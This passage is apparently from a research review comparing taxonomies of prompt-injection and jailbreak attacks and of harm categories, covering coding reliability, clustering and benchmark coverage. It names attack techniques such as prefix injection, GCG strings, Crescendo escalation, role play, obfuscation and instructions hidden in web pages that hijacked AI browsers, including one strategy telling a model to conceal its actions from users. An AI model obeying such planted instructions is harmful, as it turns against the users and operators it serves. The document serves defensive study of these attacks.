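Damianakis and Psounis included the other two syntheses in their crosswalk. They mapped every MLCommons family to PIAtlas, but only perturbation fits into a single class. Encoding abuse maps to two classes, overt carriers to three, and composition and ordering to four. Of the six techniques in the matrix, obfuscation and instructional attacks each correspond to one PIAtlas class, and persuasion and deception corresponds to two. The other three techniques are outside PIAtlas.

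The table uses these placements to compare the top levels.

| Type of attack | PIAtlas | Iyer and colleagues | MLCommons | Top levels with this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising the text | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Perturbation; encoding abuse | Three |
| Overriding instructions | Instruction manipulation | Instructional | A category within overt carriers | Two |
| Persuasion | Social engineering | Persuasion and deception | Mostly out of scope | Two |
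| Role play and fiction | Scenario framing | Part of persuasion and deception | Within overt carriers and composition | One |
| Imitating a trusted source | Structural spoofing | No separate technique | Partly within encoding abuse | One |
| Constraining the answer | Output coercion | No separate technique | No separate family | One |
| Nesting or splitting the request | Techniques in several classes | No separate technique | Composition and ordering | One |
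| Planting text in outside material | Set aside as delivery | Indirect injection | Out of scope | One |
| Using images or sound | Set aside as delivery | Cross-modal | No separate family | One |
| Exploiting the model's internals | Set aside as a kind of access | Model internals | Out of scope | One |

Disguising the text is the only top-level attack family in all three syntheses. Overriding instructions is also in all three if the second level of the MLCommons taxonomy counts, and so is inventing a situation through role play, if role play can be part of a broader technique.

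Several gaps in the table are not disagreements. MLCommons has no family for indirect injection because Maple and colleagues decided not to cover it, and PIAtlas has no class for it because Damianakis and Psounis consider it a matter of delivery. Scope is also the main reason persuasion is absent from the MLCommons top level.

The lack of a family for attacks that constrain the answer is more surprising, because forcing a model to begin its answer by agreeing is a well-known way to jailbreak it. Iyer and colleagues cite the paper by Wei and colleagues that describes this method, but their matrix must put such attacks under a broader technique, probably instructional. In the MLCommons taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis found one such attack, which supplies the start of the model's answer, filed among the wrappers.

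The taxonomies differ even on what counts as disguise. An attacker may split a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. Damianakis and Psounis call this obfuscation, but Maple and colleagues put it under composition and ordering, separate from their two families for disguised text. Matching families across taxonomies by name would miss this disagreement.

### How much the missing seventh class can show

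A set of classes can fit every earlier category without being the right set. Almost any category fits the five linguistic levels of Rao and colleagues, so those levels could probably hold all 779 categories that concern construction. Yet they divide attacks quite differently from the six classes of Damianakis and Psounis, who had to spread Rao's pragmatic techniques over four of their classes. If both schemes can fit every category, the fact that none are left over is no reason to prefer one scheme to the other.

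PIAtlas also has rules that make leftovers unlikely. Because every injection contains an instruction, coders label an attack as instruction manipulation if it passes none of the other five tests. A category from an earlier scheme can also be placed outside PIAtlas, as nearly half of them were. This is usually reasonable. "Data exfiltration", for example, describes an attacker's goal rather than how the attacker builds the text.

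Sometimes the boundary is a matter of judgement, though. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker escalates the request turn by turn. Damianakis and Psounis class the individual turns as social engineering and treat their sequence as delivery. Someone else could see the sequence as a way of building the attack and make it a seventh class. NIST, MITRE ATLAS and several other schemes in the crosswalk list this attack, although they may all have taken it from the paper that introduced it.

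Other placements are approximate, and the crosswalk marks several as the closest match. One of these is "command silent or hidden execution", a strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified in competition entries. Damianakis and Psounis place it in output coercion because the response has to hide what the model did. But under their own rules, telling a model to hide an action from the user is part of the request, which PIAtlas does not classify. Treating the strategy as out of scope would not create a seventh class, but its placement suggests how easily a mapper can assign a category to a class it does not really fit.

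Damianakis and Psounis also list alternative classes, joined by "or", in many placements where the class depends on the particular attack. Of the 41 names from the interview study that they placed in PIAtlas, 12 have more than one possible class. "Switching genres", for example, could be output coercion, obfuscation or instruction manipulation. A few broad categories can belong to any of the six classes, such as "techniques", one of the four main divisions in a taxonomy by the security company Arcanum. All of these placements count towards the 779. They support the claim that the six classes together cover what attackers do, but they are poor evidence that the boundaries between the classes are correct.

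Iyer and colleagues report the same problem in their own tree, which has much narrower categories. They describe 60 of its leaves as catch-alls, each with at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest contains 126 attacks. Six broad categories could cover nearly any attack, since even these narrow ones cover so many.

Damianakis and Psounis wrote the six definitions, decided where each earlier category fit, and validated the result themselves. They call the crosswalk an external test, but it is external only in that other people wrote the 1,488 categories. They have released the crosswalk in a form that other researchers can check. A harder test would be to have people with no stake in the definitions place the same categories, with "none of these" as an option, and compare their placements with the published ones.

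Agreement among the three syntheses is weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they draw on some of the same literature. Damianakis and Psounis had read the other two taxonomies before they published their own. Their paper and the one by Iyer and colleagues both cite Wei's paper, Greshake and colleagues' early work on indirect injection, and the paper that introduced GCG. MLCommons also used published attacks and named one of its mechanisms after DAN. Its taxonomy came out three months before the matrix, so only the matrix could have borrowed from the other.

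The 44 schemes are not independent of one another either. The Rome taxonomy, for example, draws on several of the others, and three of the schemes come from Palo Alto Networks. A category that appears in ten schemes may therefore have been discovered only once and then copied into the other nine.

Damianakis and Psounis write that the crosswalk is "evidence, not proof" that no published category requires a seventh class. They call the six classes an approximation, and the coverage of those classes a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

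Two kinds of result would count against the division into six classes. The first is a category that describes how attackers build the text and involves a part that none of the six decisions depends on. The crosswalk could have found such a category. The second is evidence that two classes are one, for instance because models weigh reasons and judge the situation in a single step. That evidence would have to come from experiments on the models, not from a crosswalk.

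The best existing candidate for a seventh class may be strings that mean nothing to a human reader but change what a model does. They include the strings that GCG finds and the odd tokens in the interview study, the contest taxonomy and Tensor Trust. Damianakis and Psounis class them as obfuscation, but obfuscation is supposed to make an instruction harder to inspect while keeping its meaning, and these strings have no meaning to keep. They reply that such strings still work through the existing classes, since GCG, for example, searches for a string that forces the model to begin with agreement, which is output coercion. This is a good answer for GCG but less convincing for the Tensor Trust token, which worked because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat it properly. To become a class under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, these strings would also need their own defence. Decoding the text does not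 help against them, but a filter for text unlike ordinary language may catch both these strings and many encoded instructions.

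## Why the taxonomies divide attacks differently, and what changes with them

Two teams can divide the same attacks differently because they sort by different axes, one uses finer categories, or one allows several labels per attack. Even with identical categories, they can report very different frequencies if their attacks come from different sources. These four causes usually act together, but the 2026 syntheses and the Rome study include some comparisons in which mostly one varies.

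### The axis

Iyer and colleagues sorted the same 507 leaves twice, so differences between their tree and their matrix come from the axis, not the data. The tree groups attacks by how researchers study and publish them, while the matrix groups them by target and technique. The matrix has no category for methods of generating attacks, so each method is placed with the attacks it produces. This helps explain why the matrix's row for bypassing safety is larger than the tree's jailbreak category.

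A taxonomy's axis also determines which differences between attacks it leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen disclosed incidents. In one, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, took over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, with a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. In another, the security company Cyberhaven directed ChatGPT's browser with a plain instruction in the visible text of a web page. Both attacks count only as instruction manipulation in PIAtlas, because neither uses special wording. A taxonomy of delivery would separate them, and the difference would matter to a site's moderators, who could easily overlook the hidden instruction.

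Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the main trick in many of these incidents was how the attack was delivered. Someone who read only the PIAtlas labels might conclude that the most damaging attacks are rather crude.

### The level of detail

A team has to decide which names refer to the same attack before it can divide attacks finely. GCG has 29 names in the 932 papers, the most of any attack, and AutoDAN, another automatic method, has 11 across 259 papers. To merge such names, Iyer and colleagues curated more than 50 clusters of variants by hand. They also wrote rules to avoid merging a specific attack such as GCG into a general term such as "gradient-based". Another team could apply different rules to the same papers and get a longer or shorter list.

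The 60 catch-all leaves have the opposite problem, since each combines attacks that a finer taxonomy would separate. The largest covers altered images, and Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing it into four groups, including one for images that contain written text. They also suggest four groups for a leaf of 57 attacks in which an AI model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

These splits would lengthen the tree without changing the team's conclusions about benchmarks. The six largest catch-alls are all in the matrix row for bypassing safety, and splitting them would not fill any empty cell or change which cells the benchmarks cover.

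Other conclusions do depend on the level of detail. Iyer and colleagues checked three benchmarks against the matrix: HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test attacks on AI agents. Together these cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), but those six cells contain about 80% of the leaves. The team prefers the lower figure because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied an area, not how dangerous it is. That objection is fair, but the number of cells does not measure danger either.

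The Rome data show a similar effect on success rates. Attacks in the goal-conflict family succeeded in 11.9% of conversations, the fifth-highest rate among the seven families. But prefix injection, one of the six techniques in that family, succeeded in 31.1% (19 of about 61 conversations). Goal-conflict attacks therefore look fairly weak when families are compared, even though one of them would rank near the top in a comparison of techniques.

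### One label or several

The MLCommons taxonomy allows one leaf per prompt, and Iyer and colleagues told their AI model to return exactly one leaf per attack. PIAtlas and the Rome taxonomy allow as many labels as apply. Damianakis and Psounis took 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. The median template has two classes and three techniques, and only 38% of the templates belong to a single class.

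If coders had to choose one class for each of these templates, the results would depend mainly on how they classified templates that fit more than one. Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the templates. Its share would be 99% if coders chose it whenever it appeared, leaving 1% for the other five classes, but only about 38% if they chose another class whenever one also applied.

Giving each template only one label would be especially likely to undercount classes that seldom occur alone. Obfuscation is the only class in 4 of the 252 templates that contain it, and output coercion is the only class in 3 of 391. Either class could therefore seem almost absent from the data, even though it occurs in hundreds of templates.

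Giarrusso and colleagues gave each conversation about 1.7 family labels on average. The most common technique depends on which conversations one counts. Benign context framing (presenting the request as research, for example) is the most common in conversations with a single technique, appearing in 51 of them, while role play is the most common in conversations that combine techniques, appearing in 331.

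A single-label rule can also create an apparent gap in the literature. The matrix cell for extracting information through indirect injection has no leaves, and Iyer and colleagues say this combination is missing from the papers they collected. But they also record that InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test it, and InjecAgent alone has 32 attacker cases that involve stealing data. The cell is probably empty because each leaf can go in only one cell. Planted text can serve several purposes, but the team assigned every leaf for indirect injection to either hijacking or disrupting the service.

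### The same categories on different data

Isolating the effect of the data requires keeping the categories, the labelling rule and the labeller the same. Damianakis and Psounis come close to this by having one AI model apply one codebook to the benchmark templates and to 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which entrants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant do something its user had not asked for. Unlike most benchmark authors, entrants faced live defences, including classifiers that screened the text, and could revise an attack after it failed.

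The table shows the percentage of templates in each class. It also shows the benchmark figures without Agent Security Bench (ASB), which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. The figures without ASB are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Class | All benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 35 | 32 | 76 |
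| Obfuscation | 5 | 9 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 52 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 15 | 12 |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The evidence is strongest for obfuscation, where the contest's figure is 69% and no benchmark uses it in more than 30% of its templates.

The evidence on social engineering is weaker. ASB contains almost none, and leaving it out reduces the gap between the benchmarks and the contest from about 37 percentage points to 15. Social engineering is more common in two of the benchmarks than in the contest, appearing in 89% of AgentDojo's templates and 82% of those in BrowseSafe, a benchmark for AI browsers. Structural spoofing is also more common in four of the smaller benchmarks than in the contest.

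The decline in scenario framing depends largely on BrowseSafe, which contains about 550 of the roughly 630 benchmark templates that use it. In eight of the thirteen benchmarks, at most 1% of templates use scenario framing, so the contest's 4% would be an increase over each of them.

The contest sample has its own bias towards submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool, and it comes from a single contest.

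The Rome challenge produced almost the reverse pattern. Giarrusso and colleagues found impersonation and fictional scenarios in 51% of the conversations, but encoding and obfuscation in only 10%. Differences in categories explain part of the contrast with LLMail-Inject, because the Rome family for impersonation includes research pretexts, which PIAtlas counts as social engineering. But role play alone appears in about a quarter of the Rome conversations, far more than the 4% for all scenario framing in LLMail-Inject.

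The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Many of the students were trying to get a chatbot to say something biased or harmful, and a story provides a pretext for saying it. The contest entrants needed to get a command past a filter and have an assistant carry it out, so disguising the command was more useful than inventing a character. A researcher who built a taxonomy from only one of these collections might well divide role play into several categories and put all disguises into one, or do the opposite, depending on which one they used.

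### How reliably people apply the boundaries

Even coders who apply the same codebook to the same attacks will sometimes choose different categories. If this happens often, some of the differences between published taxonomies may be noise.

In the study by Iyer and colleagues, two experts independently checked the AI model's labels for 115 attacks. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks (kappa 0.70) and the same matrix cell for 86.1% (kappa 0.84). Because both were judging labels the model had proposed, they probably agreed more often than they would have if they had labeled the attacks from scratch.

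The experts chose different leaves for 34 attacks. In 29 of them, one expert accepted the AI model's choice while the other preferred a more specific leaf in the same part of the tree. So the experts mostly disagreed about how specific the label should be, not about what the attack was.

Sixteen of the 34 disagreements also moved the attack to a different cell. Nine of these were about the technique and seven about the target. One of the attacks involves repetition and could count as a disguise, a way to extract information, or both, but the matrix allows only one cell per attack.

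Replacing the AI model had a larger effect. Iyer and colleagues had a second model classify 200 of the attacks, and it chose the same target as the first for 94.5% of them, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63%. When the two models agreed on the target but not the technique, they most often disagreed between persuasion and obfuscation, followed by instructional attacks and obfuscation.

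Agreement between labellers also falls with finer categories in PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis). The first author and the AI model both labelled 300 templates, and they chose the same set of classes for 87% of them but the same set of techniques for only 56%. They rarely confused one class directly with another. The team had named four difficult boundaries in advance, such as the one between a real-world pretext and a fictional frame, and the two labellers chose opposite sides of these boundaries for only two of the 300 templates.

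However, the model applied some labels more often than the author did. It labelled 110 of the 300 templates as containing obfuscation and 142 as containing social engineering, compared with the author's 100 and 131. Both classes had seemed much more common in LLMail-Inject. Correcting for the difference lowers obfuscation in the contest from 69% to 63% and social engineering from 67% to 59%. The gap in obfuscation between the contest and the benchmarks is still close to 59 percentage points, so labelling errors cannot explain it.

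The Rome categories were harder for an AI model to recognise. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the conversations from 91 successful attacks, without the chatbot's final reply, and asked which techniques were likely to make the chatbot comply. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 named an average of 26% of the families the researchers had recorded, up from 22% without it. The low scores may be partly because GPT-5 had to both spot the techniques and predict which would work.

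### Grouping the attacks without a codebook

All these reliability figures come from coders who were given the categories. Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program would group the attacks similarly without seeing the labels.

The team used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers. The numbers work like a position on a map, where texts that the encoder treats as similar are close together. Before encoding the 4,663 benchmark templates, the team replaced each attacker's request with a placeholder so that the subject of the request would matter less. A second program then sorted the positions into 33 clusters, because the PIAtlas labels contain 33 techniques, and the team compared the clusters with those labels.

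An ordinary encoder mostly captures what a text is about, so the team also ran the encoder with an instruction to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic and task. For comparison, they tried a different encoder and a simple grouping of the templates by benchmark. The table shows how well each grouping agrees with the labels, measured by adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance.

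| Grouping | All templates | Without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Same encoder without the instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Different encoder | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| By benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The instruction raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.51, so the wording of an attack contains information about how it was built. But most of that gain depends on ASB, whose 2,000 templates are the same five wrappers repeated with 400 tool names. Without ASB the gain is 0.04, and the clusters are only slightly closer to the labels than a grouping by benchmark would be.

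A more serious problem is that templates with the same set of techniques almost never shared a cluster when they came from different benchmarks. They did so 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for pairs picked at random from the whole collection. Within a benchmark, templates with the same set shared a cluster 48% of the time, compared with 9% for templates with different sets.

The clusters therefore depend heavily on each benchmark's writing style. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this and say that a better encoding would have to overcome it. So far, the test shows that a program can separate some of the different constructions within one benchmark. It has not shown that the same construction forms a recognisable group wherever it occurs, which would support the PIAtlas techniques as natural divisions.

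### AgentDojo scored under two taxonomies

Changing the taxonomy can change the assessment of a benchmark. The AgentDojo benchmark tests AI agents in simulated settings, such as an office or a bank, where an attacker has planted text in the data their tools return.

Damianakis and Psounis consider a class covered if it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. Iyer and colleagues consider a cell covered if the benchmark tests that combination of target and technique. The table shows the results of both criteria for AgentDojo and for InjecAgent, which also plants text in tool outputs.

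| | PIAtlas | Matrix of Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 6 classes (67%) | 2 of 24 cells (8%) |
| InjecAgent | 2 of 6 classes (33%) | 2 of 24 cells (8%) |
| Covered by AgentDojo | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing, obfuscation, social engineering | Indirect injection, to hijack the agent or extract information |
| Not covered by AgentDojo | Scenario framing, output coercion | The other five techniques; bypassing safety and disrupting the service |

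Much of the difference comes from the axis along which each taxonomy classifies attacks. In a typical AgentDojo attack, the planted text is presented as an important message from the user and sits inside a tag that marks it as a notice to the agent. PIAtlas classifies that text by how it is written, and identifies a command, a false identity and an imitation of a trusted format. The matrix classifies it by its outside source, so all of AgentDojo's attacks count as indirect injection, however they are worded. If the targets are ignored, AgentDojo covers four of six classes in PIAtlas but only one of six techniques in the matrix.

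The rule that each attack gets only one technique label widens the gap. If the matrix allowed several, AgentDojo's attacks could also count as instructional, persuasive and, in a few cases, obfuscated. Together with the technique already assigned, that makes four techniques with two targets each, which would fill 8 of the 24 cells, or 33%. The score would still be well below 67%, mainly because the matrix also includes targets that AgentDojo's attackers do not pursue and attacks that use images or the model's internals.

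The PIAtlas score is not very stable either. Obfuscation appears in only 3 of AgentDojo's 36 templates, and raising the threshold from 5% to 10% would reduce its coverage to three classes.

The two scores measure different things, so neither is the true coverage of AgentDojo. PIAtlas is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an agent has faced varied wording. It also shows that AgentDojo is more varied than InjecAgent, while the matrix gives the two benchmarks the same cells. The matrix is the better guide for a developer who worries that attackers will run up the agent's computing bill. None of the six public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined tests for that attack, and PIAtlas would not reveal the gap because it leaves out the attacker's goal.

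### Which conclusions survive the swap

Under either taxonomy, a good score on AgentDojo is little evidence of resistance to attacks that the benchmark leaves out, because both taxonomies show large, though different, gaps in its coverage. Claims about specific gaps depend more on which taxonomy is used. For example, the matrix shows no persuasion attacks in AgentDojo, but PIAtlas classifies 89% of AgentDojo's templates as social engineering.

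Attacks usually combine techniques, and this also holds across quite different data. Most of the benchmark templates and over 90% of the contest templates have more than one class, and Giarrusso and colleagues gave most of the Rome conversations several labels. The MLCommons taxonomy and the matrix allow only one label per attack, so they could not have shown this, but they do not contradict it.

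The most common techniques differ from study to study. Fiction and impersonation lead in Rome but are rare in LLMail-Inject, while the reverse is true of obfuscation. Each ranking describes one set of attackers with one task, so it is a poor basis for deciding which categories a general taxonomy needs.

The MLCommons and Rome rankings of attacks by success rate agree only in part. In the MLCommons test of eight models, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most successful attacks. This fits the Rome results, where impersonation had the second-highest success rate of the seven families, at 15.1%. But wrappers and schemas, such as placing a request inside a block of code, were also among the most successful in the MLCommons test. The Rome taxonomy puts similar attacks under encoding and obfuscation, its least successful family at 9.4%. The small Italian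 model may have been bad at reading disguised text. Or wrappers may work well and other disguises may not, in which case the Rome family is too broad to show the difference.

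## Whether harm taxonomies agree

Lists of harms look much more alike than lists of strategies. Violence, hate, sexual content and privacy appear in nearly all of them, often under the same names. However, the categories in most of these lists came from company policies, laws and earlier lists, not from attacks. Prompts were then gathered or written to fit them.

### Where harm categories come from

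The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' red-team study chose their own targets, so their conversations are a good source of categories that came from attacks. Anthropic (2022) reports in a policy brief on the project that its researchers annotated attacks by hand and found several distinct themes, including misinformation and digital piracy. The workers rated their misinformation attacks as more successful than their piracy attacks.

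The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue, *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, lists 20 labels for the paper by Ganguli's team, though two of them, "Other" and "N/A - Invalid attempt", do not name a harm. Some others, such as "Hate speech & offensive language" and "Violence & incitement", read like headings from a social network's rules. The annotators may have formed the groups from the attacks but named them with words they knew from content moderation.

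For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), an MLCommons working group spent ten weeks on a list of hazards and refined the definitions and subcategories by writing and reviewing prompts. Such prompts can show that a definition is unclear, but they are unlikely to reveal a missing category, because the people writing them already have the list in mind. The group made a new list because it considered the existing ones unsuitable, but it found similar categories when it compared its list with 17 others. The next version, *AILuminate* (2025), classes its 12 hazards as physical, nonphysical or contextual.

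Other teams started from documents or from someone else's list:

- Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia for training safety filters, chose core categories that overlapped with lists from OpenAI, Google, Meta and MLCommons.
- Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, combined the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's usage policies and earlier research into the categories of a benchmark called BELLS.
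- *BELLS-O* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar name and purpose, aligns three categories with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and takes the rest from a review of existing taxonomies.
- Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean benchmark that combines text and images, adopted a list that another team had published the year before.

Among these general lists of harms, only the labels from Ganguli's team and a later extension of Aegis 2.0 came from reading what people had typed. The AILuminate and Aegis 2.0 papers also have the same lead author, Shaona Ghosh.

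### Five lists side by side

The table compares five of the lists, matching categories by name and, where possible, by definition. "No" means a list has no separate category for the harm, although a broader category may include it. "Added" marks categories that Aegis 2.0 gained after annotators had used its core list. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Harm | AILuminate | Aegis 2.0 | BELLS | BELLS-O | KSAFE-MM |
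|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes, with harassment | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons | CBRN | Guns and illegal weapons | CBRN | CBRN | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Yes | Yes | No | Within harm to minors | No |
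| Cyber abuse | No | Added | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Added | No | Plagiarism only | Yes |
| Fraud | Within non-violent crimes | Added | Yes | Within harmful manipulation | No |
| Specialized advice | Yes | Added | Yes | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | Added, with politics | Yes | Within harmful manipulation | No |
| Politics | Election advice only | Added, with misinformation | No | No | Yes, with religion |
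| Government decisions | No | Added | Yes | No | No |

All five lists have categories for violence, hate, sexual content and privacy, and four have one for self-harm. Weapons categories are similarly common, but the one in Aegis 2.0 covers guns and other illegal weapons, while those in three of the other lists cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Matching categories by name alone would therefore group a request about buying a pistol with one about making a nerve agent.

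The taxonomies classify fraud and cyber abuse less consistently than one might expect, mostly because they differ in their level of detail. Both AILuminate and BELLS-O count fraud as a harm, but AILuminate groups it with theft and property damage, and BELLS-O groups it with psychological manipulation.

The lists differ more over harms to public life, such as political content, misinformation and the use of AI in government decisions. They also differ over specialized advice (unqualified advice on subjects like medicine, law and finance). Of the five lists, only the Korean one has a category for anthropomorphism, or human-like behaviour by the model.

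BELLS and BELLS-O are useful to compare because both assess filters for language models and both have 11 categories. Unlike BELLS, BELLS-O has no separate category for expert advice or government decisions, and it adds self-harm, harm to minors and a combined category for academic dishonesty and spam. These differences probably come from the taxonomies' sources, since the harms themselves can hardly have changed in a year. BELLS-O started from the EU's code, while BELLS relied partly on OpenAI's usage policies.

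### What annotators filed under "Other"

Ghosh and colleagues had 12 annotators label conversations using 12 core categories of harm, plus "Other". Annotators who chose "Other" then picked a further category from a list or described the harm in their own words. The team standardized these answers into nine more categories: illegal activity, immoral or unethical conduct, unauthorized advice, politics with misinformation and conspiracy theories, fraud, copyright, high-risk government decisions, malware, and manipulation.

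One core list of harms, chosen for its overlap with four established lists, had no category for fraud, malware or misinformation. Selecting for overlap helps to explain these gaps, because it keeps only the harms that several lists share.

It is harder to tell how many of the nine categories the annotators came up with themselves. Some may come from the supplied list, and "high risk government decision making" sounds more like a usage policy than someone's reaction to a conversation. BELLS, which drew on OpenAI's usage policies, has nearly the same category. "Illegal activity" and "immoral/unethical" are so broad that they could cover most of the core list.

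Another team's data provides better evidence for the additions. Ghosh and colleagues' safety filter became better at telling safe from unsafe material when they gave it the nine extra categories along with the core ones. They attribute the improvement to WildGuardMix, a dataset that contains many requests involving phishing, malware and unauthorized advice. These harms were evidently common enough in that dataset that leaving them off the core list mattered.

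The annotators agreed with one another about 74% of the time. That is respectable for sensitive material with many possible labels, but people with the same list and training still labeled many conversations differently.

### Six clusters in five benchmarks

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, looked for harm categories without using the benchmarks' own labels. They calculated that they needed at least 8,175 prompts, and pooled prompts from Aegis 2.0, AILuminate, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails (which has 14 harm categories) and GretelAI (which focuses on privacy). They then used an encoder to cluster the prompts, as Damianakis and Psounis did with attack templates, after reducing each encoding to two dimensions.

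They judged the clusters by their silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means prompts lie on the borders between clusters. The best practical setting scored 0.470, a moderate separation in which a typical prompt was roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. This score may overstate the separation, because the team selected the setting for its high score and measured distances on the flat map, which can distort them.

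Bennion and colleagues conclude that the prompts naturally form six categories, but the number was partly their choice. One method suggested five clusters and another six, and they chose six because the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy had led them to expect more clusters.

Using four prompts from each cluster, GPT-4 also assigned the cluster names from the Aegis 2.0 list, with labels such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. It could have answered "Other" but never did. The clusters are evidence that prompts on similar subjects resemble one another across benchmarks, but little evidence that another team would have found the Aegis 2.0 categories, since the researchers supplied those categories before the clusters were named.

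The study also found that the benchmarks cover the clusters unevenly. GretelAI concentrates on privacy, as its purpose would suggest, and WildGuardMix concentrates on self-harm. The WildGuardMix result is puzzling because Ghosh and colleagues ran their own automatic topic analysis of that dataset for the Aegis 2.0 paper and found self-harm poorly represented.

Prompt length is one possible explanation. The median prompt has over 700 characters in WildGuardMix and GretelAI, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three benchmarks. If the encoder responded to long, elaborate scenarios as well as to their subject, the cluster that GPT-4 named self-harm could contain many prompts about something else. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length may confound their results. Comparing the clusters with each benchmark's existing labels would have helped to test this explanation.

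### Forced matches

Many researchers change a harm list because they have too few prompts for some of its categories. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) wanted to predict how easily 79 models could be jailbroken. They started with 19 categories from an existing benchmark, dropped espionage and tax evasion, and merged five sparse categories into what they considered neighbouring ones. Merging weapons into violence is reasonable, but they also merged self-harm and cyberbullying into hate speech.

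Including requests about suicide under "hate speech" probably did little damage to the study's predictions, which were its purpose. But a reader who compared category names would conclude that the study covers hate speech and leaves out self-harm. A model's "hate speech" result would also partly reflect how it handles requests about suicide.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety filter that replaces AILuminate's 12 hazards with seven categories. It combines violence with weapons, defamation with hate, and privacy with intellectual property. The stated reasons are that some hazards had too little public training data and that others share features a filter can detect. These are good engineering reasons for combining categories, but they don't imply that defamation and hate, for example, are the same kind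 of harm.

*DANGERLENS* (2026), which maps categories from several benchmarks to eight types of hazard, makes finer distinctions. It separates self-harm from injury to others, and misuse of personal data from hacking. However, it maps each source category as a whole, without checking individual prompts. If a benchmark had filed self-harm prompts under hate speech, they would stay there.

#### The EU's "harmful manipulation"

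Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote AILuminate prompts in literary and scholarly styles to see whether models would still refuse them. To report the results in terms of the EU's code of practice, they mapped 15 AILuminate categories (the usual 12, with specialized advice split into four) to three risks in the code. They assigned indiscriminate weapons to CBRN, privacy and intellectual property to cyber offence, and the other 12, including violent crime, self-harm, pornography and bad legal advice, to harmful manipulation.

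BELLS-O took the same term, "harmful manipulation", from the same code and used it for scams, fraud, phishing, psychological manipulation and misinformation. It has separate categories for violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content and privacy. Two teams that both report on "harmful manipulation" could therefore have tested almost entirely different requests.

The mapping also affects what the results seem to mean. Galisai and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time for CBRN, 56.5% for cyber offence and 54.7% for harmful manipulation, and read the narrow spread as a sign of a general failure. But one category contains most of the benchmark, so its success rate will be close to the overall average of 55.8%. Within that category, the rewritten prompts seeking election advice succeeded 69% of the time.

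### A kappa of 0.053

Even a single type of harm can be hard to subdivide. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six language models sort harmful requests into 14 categories, most of them types of cyberattack, such as phishing, malware and password cracking. Each request got the label that most models chose. They measured agreement between the models with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labellers. The overall value was 0.053, close to the 0 expected from random labelling.

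The researchers attribute the low value to the large number of categories and to a conservative way of counting. They recorded only whether each model agreed with the majority label, not which label it chose. The method of counting is a convincing explanation. Suppose that five of the six models chose the same category for every request:

- Two models picked at random would match on "agree" or "disagree" 10 times out of 15, or 0.667.
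- Since five sixths of all the votes are "agree", the match expected by chance is (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 0.722.
- Kappa is then (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or −0.2.

So labellers who agreed nearly all the time would score below zero. The number of categories is a less convincing explanation, because this calculation has only two possible values however many categories there are. The score of 0.053 is poor evidence that harm labels are unreliable.

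Kappa values for individual categories are much higher, from 0.37 for malware to 0.80 for password cracking and for backdoor implantation (installing a hidden way into a system). Hossain and colleagues attribute this to narrow technical categories being easier to recognize than broad ones, which overlap in meaning. That is plausible, but some of the high values are based on very little data. The team combined each of 125 requests with 912 jailbreak strategies, and five of the six models assigned exactly 912 of the resulting prompts to password cracking, which implies a single underlying request. Under the usual formula for one category, a single request that five of the six models assign to it is enough to produce a kappa of about 0.80.

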